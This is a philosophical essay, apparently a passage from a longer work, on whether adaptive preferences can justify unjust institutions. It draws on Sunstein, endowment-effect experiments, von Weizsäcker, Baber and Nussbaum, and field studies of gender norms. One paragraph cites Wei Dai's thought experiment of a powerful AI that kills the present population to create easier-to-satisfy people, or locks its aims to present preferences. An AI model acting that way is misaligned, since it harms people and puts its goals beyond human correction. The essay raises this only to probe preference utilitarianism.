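Sunstein gave the best-known legal version of the argument in "Preferences and Politics" (1991) and *The Partial Constitution* (1993). He rejected the view, held by many economists and lawyers, that a policy is neutral if it gives people what they already want. The law has already influenced those wants, he argued, by deciding who owns what and who has authority over whom. A government that leaves the law alone is therefore shaping preferences too, and it cannot justify the law by citing wants that the law helped to create.

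Sunstein thinks a democracy may override private preferences in some cases, though he does not conclude that governments may ignore what people want. It may override them when citizens have decided together to live up to an aspiration, as when they vote to fund serious broadcasting that few of them watch. It may also do so when a preference results from unjust background conditions, or when a habit such as smoking makes a person's life worse over time. As *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* explains, Sunstein thinks anyone who accepts such exceptions must give up subjective welfarism as a theory of democracy, because subjective welfarism derives the authority of public action entirely from private preferences.

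In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, Sunstein (2017) argues that people's preferences about the environment depend on their opportunities, social norms and past consumption. He thinks attachment to the status quo helps explain why the public dislikes measures that discourage driving. If he is right, a survey in a city built for cars will tend to find support for more roads.

Part of his evidence is the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. *The Domain of Preference* notes that the effect appears even when the item adds little to a person's wealth. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of the 44 students in a class and let them sell to the other half. Since they had handed out the mugs at random, about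 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In each of four rounds of trading, between one and four did. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, and the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

Researchers still disagree about how much owning something contributes to the gap between what people ask to give it up and what they would pay to get it. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) trained people in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) also found no gap for mugs, but one remained for lottery tickets. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (2015) repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment and found a gap for mugs. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) pooled 76 studies and found that people asked about three times as much as they would pay. So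 the gap is common, but some of it may come from confusion about the task or from habits of bargaining.

The experiments are better evidence about privileged people than about deprived ones. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also asked a third group of students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Like the owners, these students would go home with either a mug or cash. But the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87, while the median owner asked $7.12. The effect therefore came mainly from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs, not from people without mugs wanting them less. A man may similarly overvalue his authority at home because he is used to having it, but the experiments do not show that his wife has stopped wanting a share of it.

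### A society of a hundred people

Suppose that a society has 50 dominant and 50 subordinate people, and that we can measure the strength of everyone's preferences in the same units. Under the old rules, each subordinate person favours keeping them by 1 unit and each dominant person favours keeping them by 3. The total in favour of the old rules is

50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200

Lawmakers reform the rules anyway, and people get used to the new ones. Each subordinate person now favours the new rules by 6. Each dominant person still opposes them, but only by 1. The total in favour of the new rules is

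50 × 6 − 50 × 1 = 250

If lawmakers count present preferences, they will keep whichever rules they start with.

We cannot conclude that people are better satisfied after the reform than before it just because 250 is more than 200. The 200 is the amount by which people with the old preferences favour the old rules over the new, and the 250 is the amount by which people with the new preferences favour the new rules over the old. We need to know people's levels of satisfaction, and more than one set of levels fits these differences. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a subordinate person and the second for a dominant person.

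| Preferences | Old rules | New rules | Total, old rules | Total, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 5, 8 | 4, 5 | 650 | 450 |
| After it, version A | 1, 8 | 7, 7 | 450 | 700 |
| After it, version B | 0, 7 | 6, 6 | 350 | 600 |

In both versions, people with the new preferences favour the new rules by 250. But reform raises total satisfaction from 650 to 700 in version A and lowers it to 600 in version B. The two versions differ only in where the scale for the new preferences starts. To choose between them, we need a common zero, a level of satisfaction that means the same before and after people's preferences change. The lottery method cannot provide one, because the zero on each lottery-based scale is arbitrary. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, says that utilities based on different preferences are not comparable. A hedonist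 at least has a natural candidate for zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The problem does not arise if subordinate people already want reform, and whether they usually do is a question of fact. If each of them favours it by 5 under the old rules, the total in favour of reform is

50 × 5 − 50 × 3 = 100

and a preference utilitarian can support reform at once, without correcting anyone's preferences.

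More generally, if each subordinate person favours reform by x, the net total for reform is 50(x − 3). The old rules therefore survive if x is 2, even though every subordinate person dislikes them. Critics of preference utilitarianism usually worry about victims who have learned to accept injustice, but counting preferences can also preserve injustice because those who benefit from it are strongly attached to it. In the original example, the dominant group supplies 150 of the 200 units of preference for the old rules.

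Each dominant person opposes reform by three units, but only one is left after he has got used to the new rules, so the other two come from being used to the old ones. If lawmakers counted only the lasting unit, reform would win whenever x was more than 1. Many people would exclude some of the dominant group's preferences altogether, such as a wish to keep others down, but they would need a reason to do so. A utilitarian who counts every preference can still say that a temporary loss should weigh less than a permanent one.

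The old rules can also affect how much a preference counts, if lawmakers measure preferences by what people would pay. Suppose a unit of preference is worth $100 to a dominant person but only $20 to a subordinate person, because she has less money. If she favours reform by 5, she would pay $100 for it, and her whole group would pay $5,000. If each dominant person opposes it by 3, he would pay $300 to prevent it, and his group would pay $15,000. A cost-benefit analyst would then reject a reform that a preference utilitarian supports, even if nobody's preferences had adapted.

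### Present, later and lasting preferences

A preference utilitarian who wants to escape this result can ask whether present preferences are the right ones to count. Counting them has some advantages, since lawmakers can find out what they are and the people who have to live through a reform get a say in it. Present preferences may also include concern for others, as when a woman who has accepted her own position wants something better for her daughter. But if people lack such concerns, nothing else in the count replaces them. *Should we all be welfare economists?* argues that a society could act wrongly even if every living member thought herself better off, because it might have ignored future generations whose values and preferences had not yet formed.

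Lawmakers could instead approve a change if people will favour it once they are used to it. The reform in the example passes this test by 250. But a return to the old rules would also pass, by 200, once people were used to them again, so lawmakers could not use the test to choose between the two. A government could also use it to justify any change that leads people to approve of it, such as abolishing elections and teaching the next generation to distrust them.

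If lawmakers count preferences at all times, they add up people's satisfaction in each year, measured by the preferences people have that year. Suppose people take five years to get used to the reform, and lawmakers look fifty years ahead. Without reform, total satisfaction is 650 × 50 = 32,500. With reform, it is 450 × 5 + 700 × 45 = 33,750 in version A, but only 29,250 in version B. Counting preferences at all times is probably the most natural rule for a utilitarian, who should care about satisfaction whenever it occurs, but lawmakers can't apply it until someone has found the common zero.

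Preference utilitarianism also leaves open whose preferences count. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai imagines a very powerful AI that counts everyone who ever lives. It might kill the present population and create people who are easier to satisfy. If it instead counts only the people alive when it makes each decision, its aims change as people are born and die, and it can serve its current aims better by making itself keep counting only the people alive now. The preferences of people who lived at one arbitrary date would then govern the whole future. The problem can arise without AI, since the founders of a state could do much the same with a constitution that nobody can amend.

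In the hundred-person society, counting only the preferences that persist whatever the rules are gives the decision to the people who benefit from the injustice. The dominant group prefers the old rules both before and after the reform, but subordinate people change sides, so their preferences drop out. Even if we count each dominant person's preference at its lower strength of 1, the result is 50 for the old rules and nothing for the new. It seems reasonable to trust persistent preferences more than ones that come and go, but persistence doesn't show that a preference is untainted.

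A defender of the rule could look for more basic preferences that last. Subordinate people may want health and security under both sets of rules, even if their view of which rules provide them changes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) considers a similar proposal, that we should follow whichever of a person's conflicting preferences fits best with the rest of her attitudes. If a man takes cake at the canteen, regrets it and wants to run a marathon, his other attitudes favour fruit. The article argues that this may work for small changes, such as moving the cake, but not for large ones, because they may alter the other attitudes too. A reform of the family or of property rights is surely a large change.

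### Changing people's minds instead of the rules

A preference utilitarian normally tries to change the world to suit people's preferences. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that the theory also allows changing people's preferences to suit the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can give her an apple or make her want the banana. If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, neither method is better in itself.

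Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change someone's preferences. When a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. When a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea but she wants the mountains, a friend should try to get one of them to prefer the other's choice.

An obvious objection is that people do not want others to tamper with their preferences. Zinke replies that we could change that wish first, and then the preference it protects. A preference utilitarian has a better answer than she allows if he already thinks that a parent's wish for her children counts after her death. If a preference can still count after the person who had it has died, it can presumably still count after someone has removed it. But then a man's childhood wish to drive trains may also still count, which is hard to believe.

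In Zinke's own objection, a "preference adjustment machine" deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximize preference satisfaction without improving anything else, yet we ought to do it if satisfaction is all that matters.

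One way to resist is to deny that creating and satisfying a new preference does any good. The philosopher Christoph Fehige takes this view, holding that preferences matter only when they are frustrated, which makes things worse. On this view, there is no reason to make people care about the fish. But the view gives no grounds for objecting to the machine's first step, because deleting a frustrated preference also removes the frustration. Resignation has the same effect when a subordinate person gives up wanting what she cannot have.

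Zinke suggests a principle that would rule out the machine: we should satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only when they cannot be satisfied. But she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the natural reasons for it appeal to autonomy or to being the author of one's own preferences, which have no value of their own in preference utilitarianism.

Her principle also offers less protection than it seems to. She permits changing preferences when they conflict, and the preferences of dominant and subordinate groups do conflict. A government could teach dominant people to accept equality or subordinate people to accept their position, and the principle does not determine which it should do. A utilitarian can reply that indoctrination is expensive and often fails, and that people live in fear when they know their government practises it. This is a good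 argument against propaganda aimed at adults, but a weaker one against ordinary upbringing, which costs little and alarms hardly anyone. Mill thought husbands had secured their wives' obedience through such upbringing.

### Von Weizsäcker on improvement without cycles

Von Weizsäcker thinks economists can still speak of progress when preferences favour the present state of affairs. He calls a person's preferences adaptive if she values her situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, than she would if she were in one of them. More exactly, her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x while used to x, she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. If she lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, for example, she will still prefer Paris after she moves there. This definition is broader than Elster's, because it covers attachment to good things as well as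 resignation to bad ones.

Someone with adaptive preferences may prefer whichever of A and B she has, much as the hundred-person society favours whichever rules it has. Von Weizsäcker asks whether she could still get from A to B by small steps, each of which she prefers at the time, and calls such a sequence an improvement path. An improvement path would be poor evidence of progress if it could lead her back to where she began.

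Without further assumptions, adaptive preferences can lead a person in a circle. Suppose that a person ranks three options, A, B and C, from best to worst. When she is used to A, her order is B, A, C. Once she is used to B, it is C, B, A, and once she is used to C, it is A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, but she will move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and approve of every step.

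Von Weizsäcker proves that such cycles are impossible under certain conditions. The options must be baskets of goods, more of everything must always be better, and small differences between baskets must not cause sudden jumps in preference. Two further conditions limit how a person's ranking can change as she gets used to different baskets.

He also gives a much simpler proof, which assumes that we can compare satisfaction before and after a change of preferences, and that people get the most satisfaction from any basket once they are used to it. Suppose a person is used to a basket that gives her a satisfaction of 5. She moves to a basket that she rates at 6, gets used to it and rates it at 7, then moves to another that she rates at 8. Her satisfaction never falls, so she cannot return to the first basket. This proof requires the common zero that the hundred-person example lacked, but his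 longer proof does not.

If there are no cycles and some further conditions hold, von Weizsäcker can rank all baskets by a function V, where V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y. An economist can then call one basket better than another without choosing between old and new preferences.

The result shows that a bias towards the present does not rule out reform. Suppose that the subordinate group opposes a complete change in the rules but favours schooling for girls by 2, while the dominant group opposes it by 1. The total for this smaller reform is 50. Women who have been to school may then want property rights, which their mothers never thought to ask for. Lawmakers who count only present preferences could therefore make large changes through a series of small reforms.

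But the theorem does not guarantee that such a path exists. Von Weizsäcker accepts that people can get stuck with an option that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. In his example, Britain, Germany and Switzerland each strongly prefer their own health care system. He suspects that two of the three could do better but doubts that voters in any of them would agree to switch.

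The theorem also applies to one person choosing among baskets of goods, whereas a society includes people who lose by a reform. Laws on marriage or voting are not quantities that everyone wants more of. They are more like the three separate options A, B and C, among which cycles can occur. For society as a whole, von Weizsäcker argues that if people favour a project beforehand, they will, barring mistakes, still favour it afterwards. He does not claim the reverse. Some projects, such as the reform in the hundred-person society, never happen because people oppose them beforehand, even though they would approve of them afterwards. He himself says that a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate.

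His remedy is a market, in which an entrepreneur can launch a product before most people want it, and they may come to want it later. Steve Jobs did this at Apple. Reformers can sometimes do something similar, as SEWA did when it lent money to Vasanti without seeking her neighbours' approval. But nobody can introduce equal inheritance or votes for women through a market.

The absence of cycles can even make entrenchment worse. If an improvement path leads from A to B, none leads back from B to A. Suppose people gave up their political freedoms one at a time, each in return for a little more comfort, and stopped missing each freedom before they gave up the next. If von Weizsäcker's conditions held, V would rank their final state above the first, and they could never recover their freedom by steps they approved of at the time.

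In a later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) argues that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. Sunstein would accept the point about stability, but he would say that people's attachment to an institution cannot make it legitimate if the institution produced that attachment by unjustly limiting what they could do.

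## Whether people who accept deprivation prefer it

In the hundred-person society, each subordinate person started out favouring the old rules by one unit. H. E. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that many real people in such a position favour the rules they live under. She argues that most women who put up with poverty and mistreatment would rather live differently, but reasonably believe that they can't. If she is right, a utilitarian who tries to satisfy their preferences has a reason to change unjust arrangements.

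### Settling for an option and preferring it

Preference, unlike desire, is a comparison between things. The sociologist Freese (2008) notes that we can want neither of two things and still prefer one, as a patient may when choosing between two painful operations. Baber's example is a woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise have to beg and sleep in the street. Given her preferences, she is better off staying, but she is still badly off. Baber concludes that we can use a preference theory to judge which of two lives is better for someone, but not whether either is good.

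She also treats a preference as a disposition to make an informed choice rather than as a feeling, so people may not know they have it. A student who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit, if she would choose it after learning about it. People can also have preferences about things they will never get the chance to choose.

On this account, the fox in Elster's fable never stopped preferring the grapes. Baber considers three outcomes for him, from best to worst: eating the grapes, going without them but not feeling frustrated, and going without them and feeling frustrated. When the fox can't reach the grapes, he avoids the worst outcome by deciding that they are sour. But he would still jump for them if they came within reach, so he has changed only his feelings and his opinion about what he prefers.

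Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, has a similar ranking. She would most like a better job and no outrage, then her present job without outrage, and last her present job with outrage. Since nobody will give her a better job, she does as well as she can by not getting upset. Baber thinks Jayamma judges her prospects sensibly, by looking at what happens to other women like her. Nussbaum thought Jayamma did not see her treatment as wrong, which Baber calls highly speculative. But Baber's claim that Jayamma would readily take a better job is also a guess, though a very plausible one.

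Vasanti's decision to stay with her violent husband depended on her expectations too. She would have liked best a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to no home at all. Suppose that these three outcomes have values of 1, 0.4 and 0 for her, and that her own family will take her in with probability p if she leaves. The expected value of leaving is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

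so she will stay if she thinks p is below 0.4. A low estimate was reasonable, because it was not the custom for families to take daughters back. Hers did, and she left. An observer who concluded from her years in the marriage that she didn't mind the beatings would have mistaken her pessimism for a preference.

### Why improving a life is better than adjusting to it

If welfare were simply the absence of unmet desires, a government could help Jayamma equally well by finding her a better job or by teaching her not to want one, which might be cheaper. Baber agrees with Nussbaum that a theory with this result is unacceptable. But Jayamma would rather have a better job than lose the desire for one, though she would prefer either to wanting a better job and not having it. By her own ranking, then, losing the desire would help her less than the job would.

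Baber makes the same point with her own diet. She prefers bread and cheese to vegetables and tofu, but has trained herself not to crave bread and cheese. As long as cheese makes her gain weight, she is better off without the craving. If someone invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton, she would be better off still, because she could have both the cheese and her peace of mind.

Elster thought the Stoic's deliberate self-training was better than the fox's self-deception. Baber holds that autonomy matters only as a means to satisfying preferences, and that self-deception may even be the better method because it takes less effort. Either way, the person has adjusted to her life without improving it.

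This also answers part of Zinke's objection that a preference utilitarian could satisfy people by changing what they want. If a woman becomes resigned to her position but would still choose a better one, her preference for the better one remains unsatisfied. Zinke's preference adjustment machine is still a problem because it would change what people are disposed to choose, and Baber's argument gives no reason to think this would be bad for them once it had happened.

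A preference theorist can now say that unjust institutions harm Jayamma by keeping her from things she ranks more highly than what she has. Baber admits that this is not enough to determine how to distribute resources. She suggests adding a separate principle, such as judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. A utilitarian also has to know how strongly Jayamma prefers a better job, which her ranking does not show. Measuring this by the lottery method would require asking her to compare gambles over jobs she has never had.

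Lawmakers would also struggle to find out what people are disposed to choose, since a resigned woman may ask for very little. Baber's argument therefore defends preference satisfaction better as an account of what is good for people than as a guide for governments that have to rely on what people ask for.

### What people do when their options improve

Baber's account predicts that people will take a better option once they believe they can have it. If Jayamma accepted equal pay on the day the owner offered it, Baber would have the better explanation, because she would hardly have had time to form a new preference. If she understood the offer and risked nothing by accepting it, but still refused, that would support Nussbaum's claim that injustice can limit what people want.

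Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. Her example is a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which employees became attached to the robbers holding them hostage. One hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages weren't eager to take the chance to escape, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options when they believed they could get them.

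The women of Andhra Pradesh, who began to demand clean water after the government programme, are harder to classify. Baber thinks they had always preferred clean water and had now learned they might get it. She finds it absurd to suppose they would earlier have said they enjoyed malnutrition. But Nussbaum need not suppose this, since a woman can give little thought to clean water without liking dirty water.

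People's choices after a long programme are weak evidence of what they would have chosen before it. Someone who enjoys running after a month of training may not have preferred running when he started. Refusals raise a similar difficulty. When a woman turns down a better option, Baber can say that the woman lacks information or doesn't trust the offer, and this will often be true. But Baber needs independent evidence for it, because otherwise no choice could count against her view.

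Baber also assumes that a person either prefers one of any two states of affairs or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often don't have a complete ranking and don't need one. If you are choosing among five objects and know which you like best, you don't have to rank the other four. A woman who has never thought about running for office may have no preference about it, in which case telling her about the possibility would create a preference instead of revealing one. She is much less likely to lack a preference about clean water, because she has always had some reason to compare it with dirty water.

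Field studies can help distinguish three kinds of change. People may learn what others around them think, learn what is possible, or come to want something different. The first two fit Baber's account, since either can lead someone to choose differently without changing her preferences. The third fits Nussbaum's better, particularly if the people who change are those the old arrangement harmed.

### Learning what other people think

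The clearest evidence for Baber's view comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of neighbours. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

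The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Each man could take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that 23.5 per cent of the uninformed men chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of the informed men. The difference is 2.1 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

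Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men three to five months later. Among the informed men, 16 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Six per cent of the informed men said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

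Most of these men already supported women's right to work, so the information probably changed what they expected their neighbours to think of them. Some may also have changed their minds, since the researchers did not ask for their opinions again. But the estimated effect was the same among men who had supported that right from the start.

The custom held back the wives rather than the men, so the experiment does not show what the wives preferred. In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company approached about 300 women who had expressed interest in telephoning people from home. It offered them a choice between one day of that work and a similar job interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20 per cent more and covered transport. It also told a random group of the women that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. That raised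 the share of women choosing the malls from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up to work there from 15 to 26 per cent.

A woman could change her choice without changing her preferences. Suppose she thinks the better-paid job is worth 4 units more to her than the job at home, but expects that taking it would bring disapproval, which she counts as a loss of 6 units. She stays at home. If she learns that the loss from disapproval will probably be only 2 units, she goes out to work. She now expects less harm from disapproval, but she likes higher pay and dislikes disapproval as much as she did before.

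About two-thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home. They may have had children to look after or disliked approaching strangers, and all had originally been interested in working from home. Their choice is therefore poor evidence that custom had limited what they wanted, but it does show that better information and higher pay do not lead everyone to work outside the home.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's work affects her family. People may support a woman's right to work and still have reservations about her working, and asking whether women "should be allowed" to work would not reveal those reservations.

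*Norms Behind Closed Doors* (Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether information changes attitudes, in a trial of 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá, Colombia. Nearly everyone supported working mothers, but men and women underestimated other people's support, especially men's. The researchers gave a random group personalised information about local attitudes. The paper's January 2026 version reports that this corrected some of their beliefs about others but did not change their own attitudes. Even so, men became 9 percentage points more likely to put their wives first for a scarce career opportunity.

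Women's choices about the opportunity hardly changed, though the informed women reported looking harder for work. The effects occurred mainly among women already active in the labour market. For them, the trial supports Baber's view that people can act differently without wanting anything new. It provides less evidence about women who had stayed out of the labour market, whose preferences Nussbaum would be more inclined to question.

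Beliefs about other people can also affect a person's own opinions. Cortés, Koşar and colleagues (2022) asked people what a mother with a young child should do about work in several hypothetical situations. Respondents overestimated how conservative the people around them were, and those who learned the truth changed their own recommendations. They also gave more money to an organisation that promotes women's employment. If people rely on their neighbours' opinions to form their own, information about others may change their values as well as their expectations. These results are consistent with both Baber's and Nussbaum's views.

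### Learning what is possible

A 1993 Indian law reserved the leadership of some village councils for women. Officials chose those councils at random, which made it possible to test whether seeing women lead changes people's ambitions. For *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages in West Bengal. Parents had lower ambitions for their daughters than for their sons, and girls had lower ambitions for themselves than boys did. In villages that had reserved the post for women in two elections, the gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never reserved it. Girls in the villages with two reservations also caught up with boys in schooling.

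The researchers found no sign that women's job opportunities had improved, so they thought the leaders had mainly served as role models. Baber can say the girls adjusted their plans after learning that a woman could hold power. But Nussbaum can point out that low expectations had limited the girls' hopes, and that a change in the law raised them. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know whether girls in the other villages would also have chosen more schooling and a career if they had thought these were possible.

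An earlier study by Beaman and colleagues, *Powerful Women* (2009), did distinguish tastes from beliefs. Villagers listened to identical speeches read by a man or a woman, and those who had never had a female leader rated the woman as less effective. This bias disappeared among men who had lived under a female leader, but villagers still said that they preferred male leaders. Experience corrected a belief about what women could do without changing a taste, so one can change without the other, as Baber says. But the taste that remained favoured the existing order.

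Television gives people much vaguer information about other ways of living. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed households in rural India for three years while cable television spread. They reported that women in villages that got cable became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or to want their next child to be a boy, and that they gained more say in household decisions. Some of these changes appeared in the same year that cable arrived.

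In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results, but found them less robust than they had appeared. The survey covered 180 villages, only 21 of which got cable for the first time during the study. It asked women whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations. Cable reduced the average number of situations in which women approved of beating by 0.16. The reduction was 0.11, and only marginally significant, after excluding a question about money that the original article had described wrongly. Cable had no detectable effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation.

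The effect also depended on education. Cable reduced the number of situations by 0.32 among women with some schooling, but by only about 0.06 among women with none, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. Iversen and Palmer-Jones suspect that something else may have been changing in the villages at the same time, because they expect television to alter attitudes more slowly.

If the effects are real, they fit either account. A woman may learn from a television drama that wives elsewhere do not accept beatings, or the drama may persuade her that nobody should. The weak result for uneducated women is harder to reconcile with the view that seeing how others live is usually enough. But many of these women seldom watched television, so they may not have received the information.

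### Whether poor people expect less

David Clark and Mozaffar Qizilbash (2008), in *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*, asked people in poor South African communities what they considered essential. The respondents often named housing, food, water and work, much as better-off people might. This counts against the idea that poor people forget the value of basic goods. If deprivation generally taught people to prefer less, those who had been poor for a long time should name fewer things as necessary for a good life. But someone who calls housing essential may still expect only a very modest house, so the answers don't show that poor people's standards are as high as other people's.

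Tania Burchardt (2005), in *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?*, used a British panel survey to compare people who had similar incomes but had reached them in different ways. People seemed to get used to a rise in income more readily than to a fall. Those who had lost income tended to be less satisfied than others with the same income. This suggests that people do not quickly accept having less, which is the opposite of what an unjust government would want.

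But Burchardt's study, like the German study of poverty, is weak evidence about people who have been poor all their lives. Satisfaction with income is also different from a preference about it. A woman may call her income satisfactory because she expects no more, and still take a raise if offered one. Burchardt's evidence can show that expectations affect how people judge their position, which Baber and Nussbaum both accept, but it cannot settle whether poor people would choose to remain poor.

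### People who endorse the norm that harms them

Clean water and higher pay are easy cases for Baber because nearly everyone would take them. Women who say that a husband is right to beat a disobedient wife are a harder case. She cites surveys in which at least a third of women in 19 countries, and 96 per cent in Rwanda, said that beating could be acceptable.

Baber doubts that all the women who said a husband is sometimes "justified" in beating his wife were expressing a moral view. A woman who knows only one code of conduct may answer by saying what that code allows, much as someone might explain when a referee may send off a player. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Research in seven African countries found that secondary education and household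 wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. Baber thinks educated women know about other ways of life, and so can distinguish what their neighbours permit from what is right.

The Indian television study partly supports her caution about surveys. Iversen and Palmer-Jones noticed that about 80 per cent of women in its Tamil Nadu sample seemed to approve of beating a wife whose parents had not provided the expected money or jewellery, while a national survey put the figure at 3.1 per cent. The television survey had actually asked about a wife who misused household money. The women may well have been applying a detailed local rule that treated misusing money as an offence but not a small dowry. But people can apply a rule and also believe in it, so Baber's explanation does not exclude Nussbaum's.

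Education may also persuade women to adopt different values, which would explain a fall in approval over ten years just as well. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran (2022) tested whether schools can do this. Randomly chosen schools in the Indian state of Haryana held classroom discussions about gender equality for more than two years. Pupils' attitudes became more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to changing about 16 per cent of the attitudes that opposed it. The effect was still there two years after the programme ended. Pupils also reported behaving more equally, though the evidence from choices with real consequences was weak.

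Teaching people about their rights may have a similar effect. Colombia's 1991 constitution included principles of gender equality, and school courses on it were compulsory. *Constitutions, education and gender norms change* compares Colombians who took these courses with those who did not. The courses increased support for equality, particularly among men. The effect was stronger in households with a younger woman, perhaps because the men wanted her to have better opportunities.

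These two studies come closest to showing that people's values changed, and they fit Nussbaum's view that law and education shape what people consider acceptable. They are weaker evidence that victims of injustice had preferred their position, because many of the pupils in Haryana were boys and the Colombian courses affected men more than women. A girl who once agreed that wives should obey their husbands may also still have preferred to make her own decisions. But the results suggest that reformers can reduce the opposition of people who benefit from an unjust arrangement, which would help reform in the hundred-person society even if subordinate people had wanted reform all along.

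Baber finds programmes that set out to change poor women's attitudes patronising, and thinks the women need money and good public services instead. Her objection is strong against a programme that treats Jayamma as confused about whether she wants higher pay. But the Saudi women would not have learned what men thought just by having more money, and girls' ambitions rose in West Bengal although their job prospects did not improve. On Baber's own account, people can fail to get what they prefer because they do not know what is possible, so she has good reason to support programmes that tell them.

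The hardest case for Baber is a woman who would rather not be beaten but thinks it would be wrong to disobey her husband. Baber says that, other things being equal, this woman prefers to avoid the beating, and that she chooses otherwise because of her moral code. But obeying the code may matter to her as much as avoiding pain. If we set aside the code to discover what she really prefers, we could just as well set aside the pain. Baber needs a reason to treat the code as an obstacle to the woman's preferences and the wish to avoid pain as one of them.

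Her reason is that the woman might give up the code if she knew about other codes, as some women surely would. Baber concedes that other women might know all the relevant facts, understand other moral codes and still prefer to live by one that subordinates them and permits beating. Baber's theory implies that a woman with that preference is better off living by the code. Nussbaum would still say that such a woman is entitled to protection from violence.

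## Whether preferences can be corrected without a theory of the good

Baber expects some women to give up a moral code that permits beating once they know about other codes. To find out whether a particular woman would, someone has to decide how much to tell her, and what else about her to change, before asking what she wants. Some mistakes are easy to correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know the marriage would fail. Even economists who let people judge their own standard of living usually let an expert correct someone who doesn't realise how unhealthy they are. Nussbaum compares this kind of correction to giving someone eyeglasses.

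Better information will not help a woman who already understands her situation and accepts it. Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton proposed more thorough procedures, hoping to correct people's preferences without first deciding what is worth preferring.

### Three procedures and one refusal

Suppose that Meera works at a brick kiln and hands her wages to her husband, who spends much of the money on himself. The owner offers to pay her wages into an account of her own. Her husband would neither hit her nor leave her if she accepted, but she prefers to refuse. The things she could buy for herself and her children count for 4 units in favour of the account. Four considerations count against it:

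- She believes, wrongly, that the bank charges women high fees (1 unit).
- An aunt lost her savings, and Meera has concluded that women can't manage money (1 unit).
- Her mother taught her that a wife who keeps her own wages should be ashamed (3 units).
- Her father left when she was small and the family went hungry, so she dreads displeasing her husband (2 units).

She therefore favours refusing by 3 units. Unlike Jayamma as Baber understands her, Meera turns down the better arrangement when she can have it.

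Harsanyi would give Meera all the relevant facts, have her reason as carefully as possible, and put her in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". He counts whatever she would then prefer as her true preference. The facts remove her belief about fees, and careful reasoning removes the conclusion she drew from one aunt, but she still prefers to refuse the account by 1 unit. The result depends on whether her dread makes her unfit to choose. In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi mentions strong emotions that "at the moment greatly hinder rational choice", which sounds more like a fit of panic than a lifelong anxiety. If he would also remove the dread, she prefers to accept the account by 1 unit.

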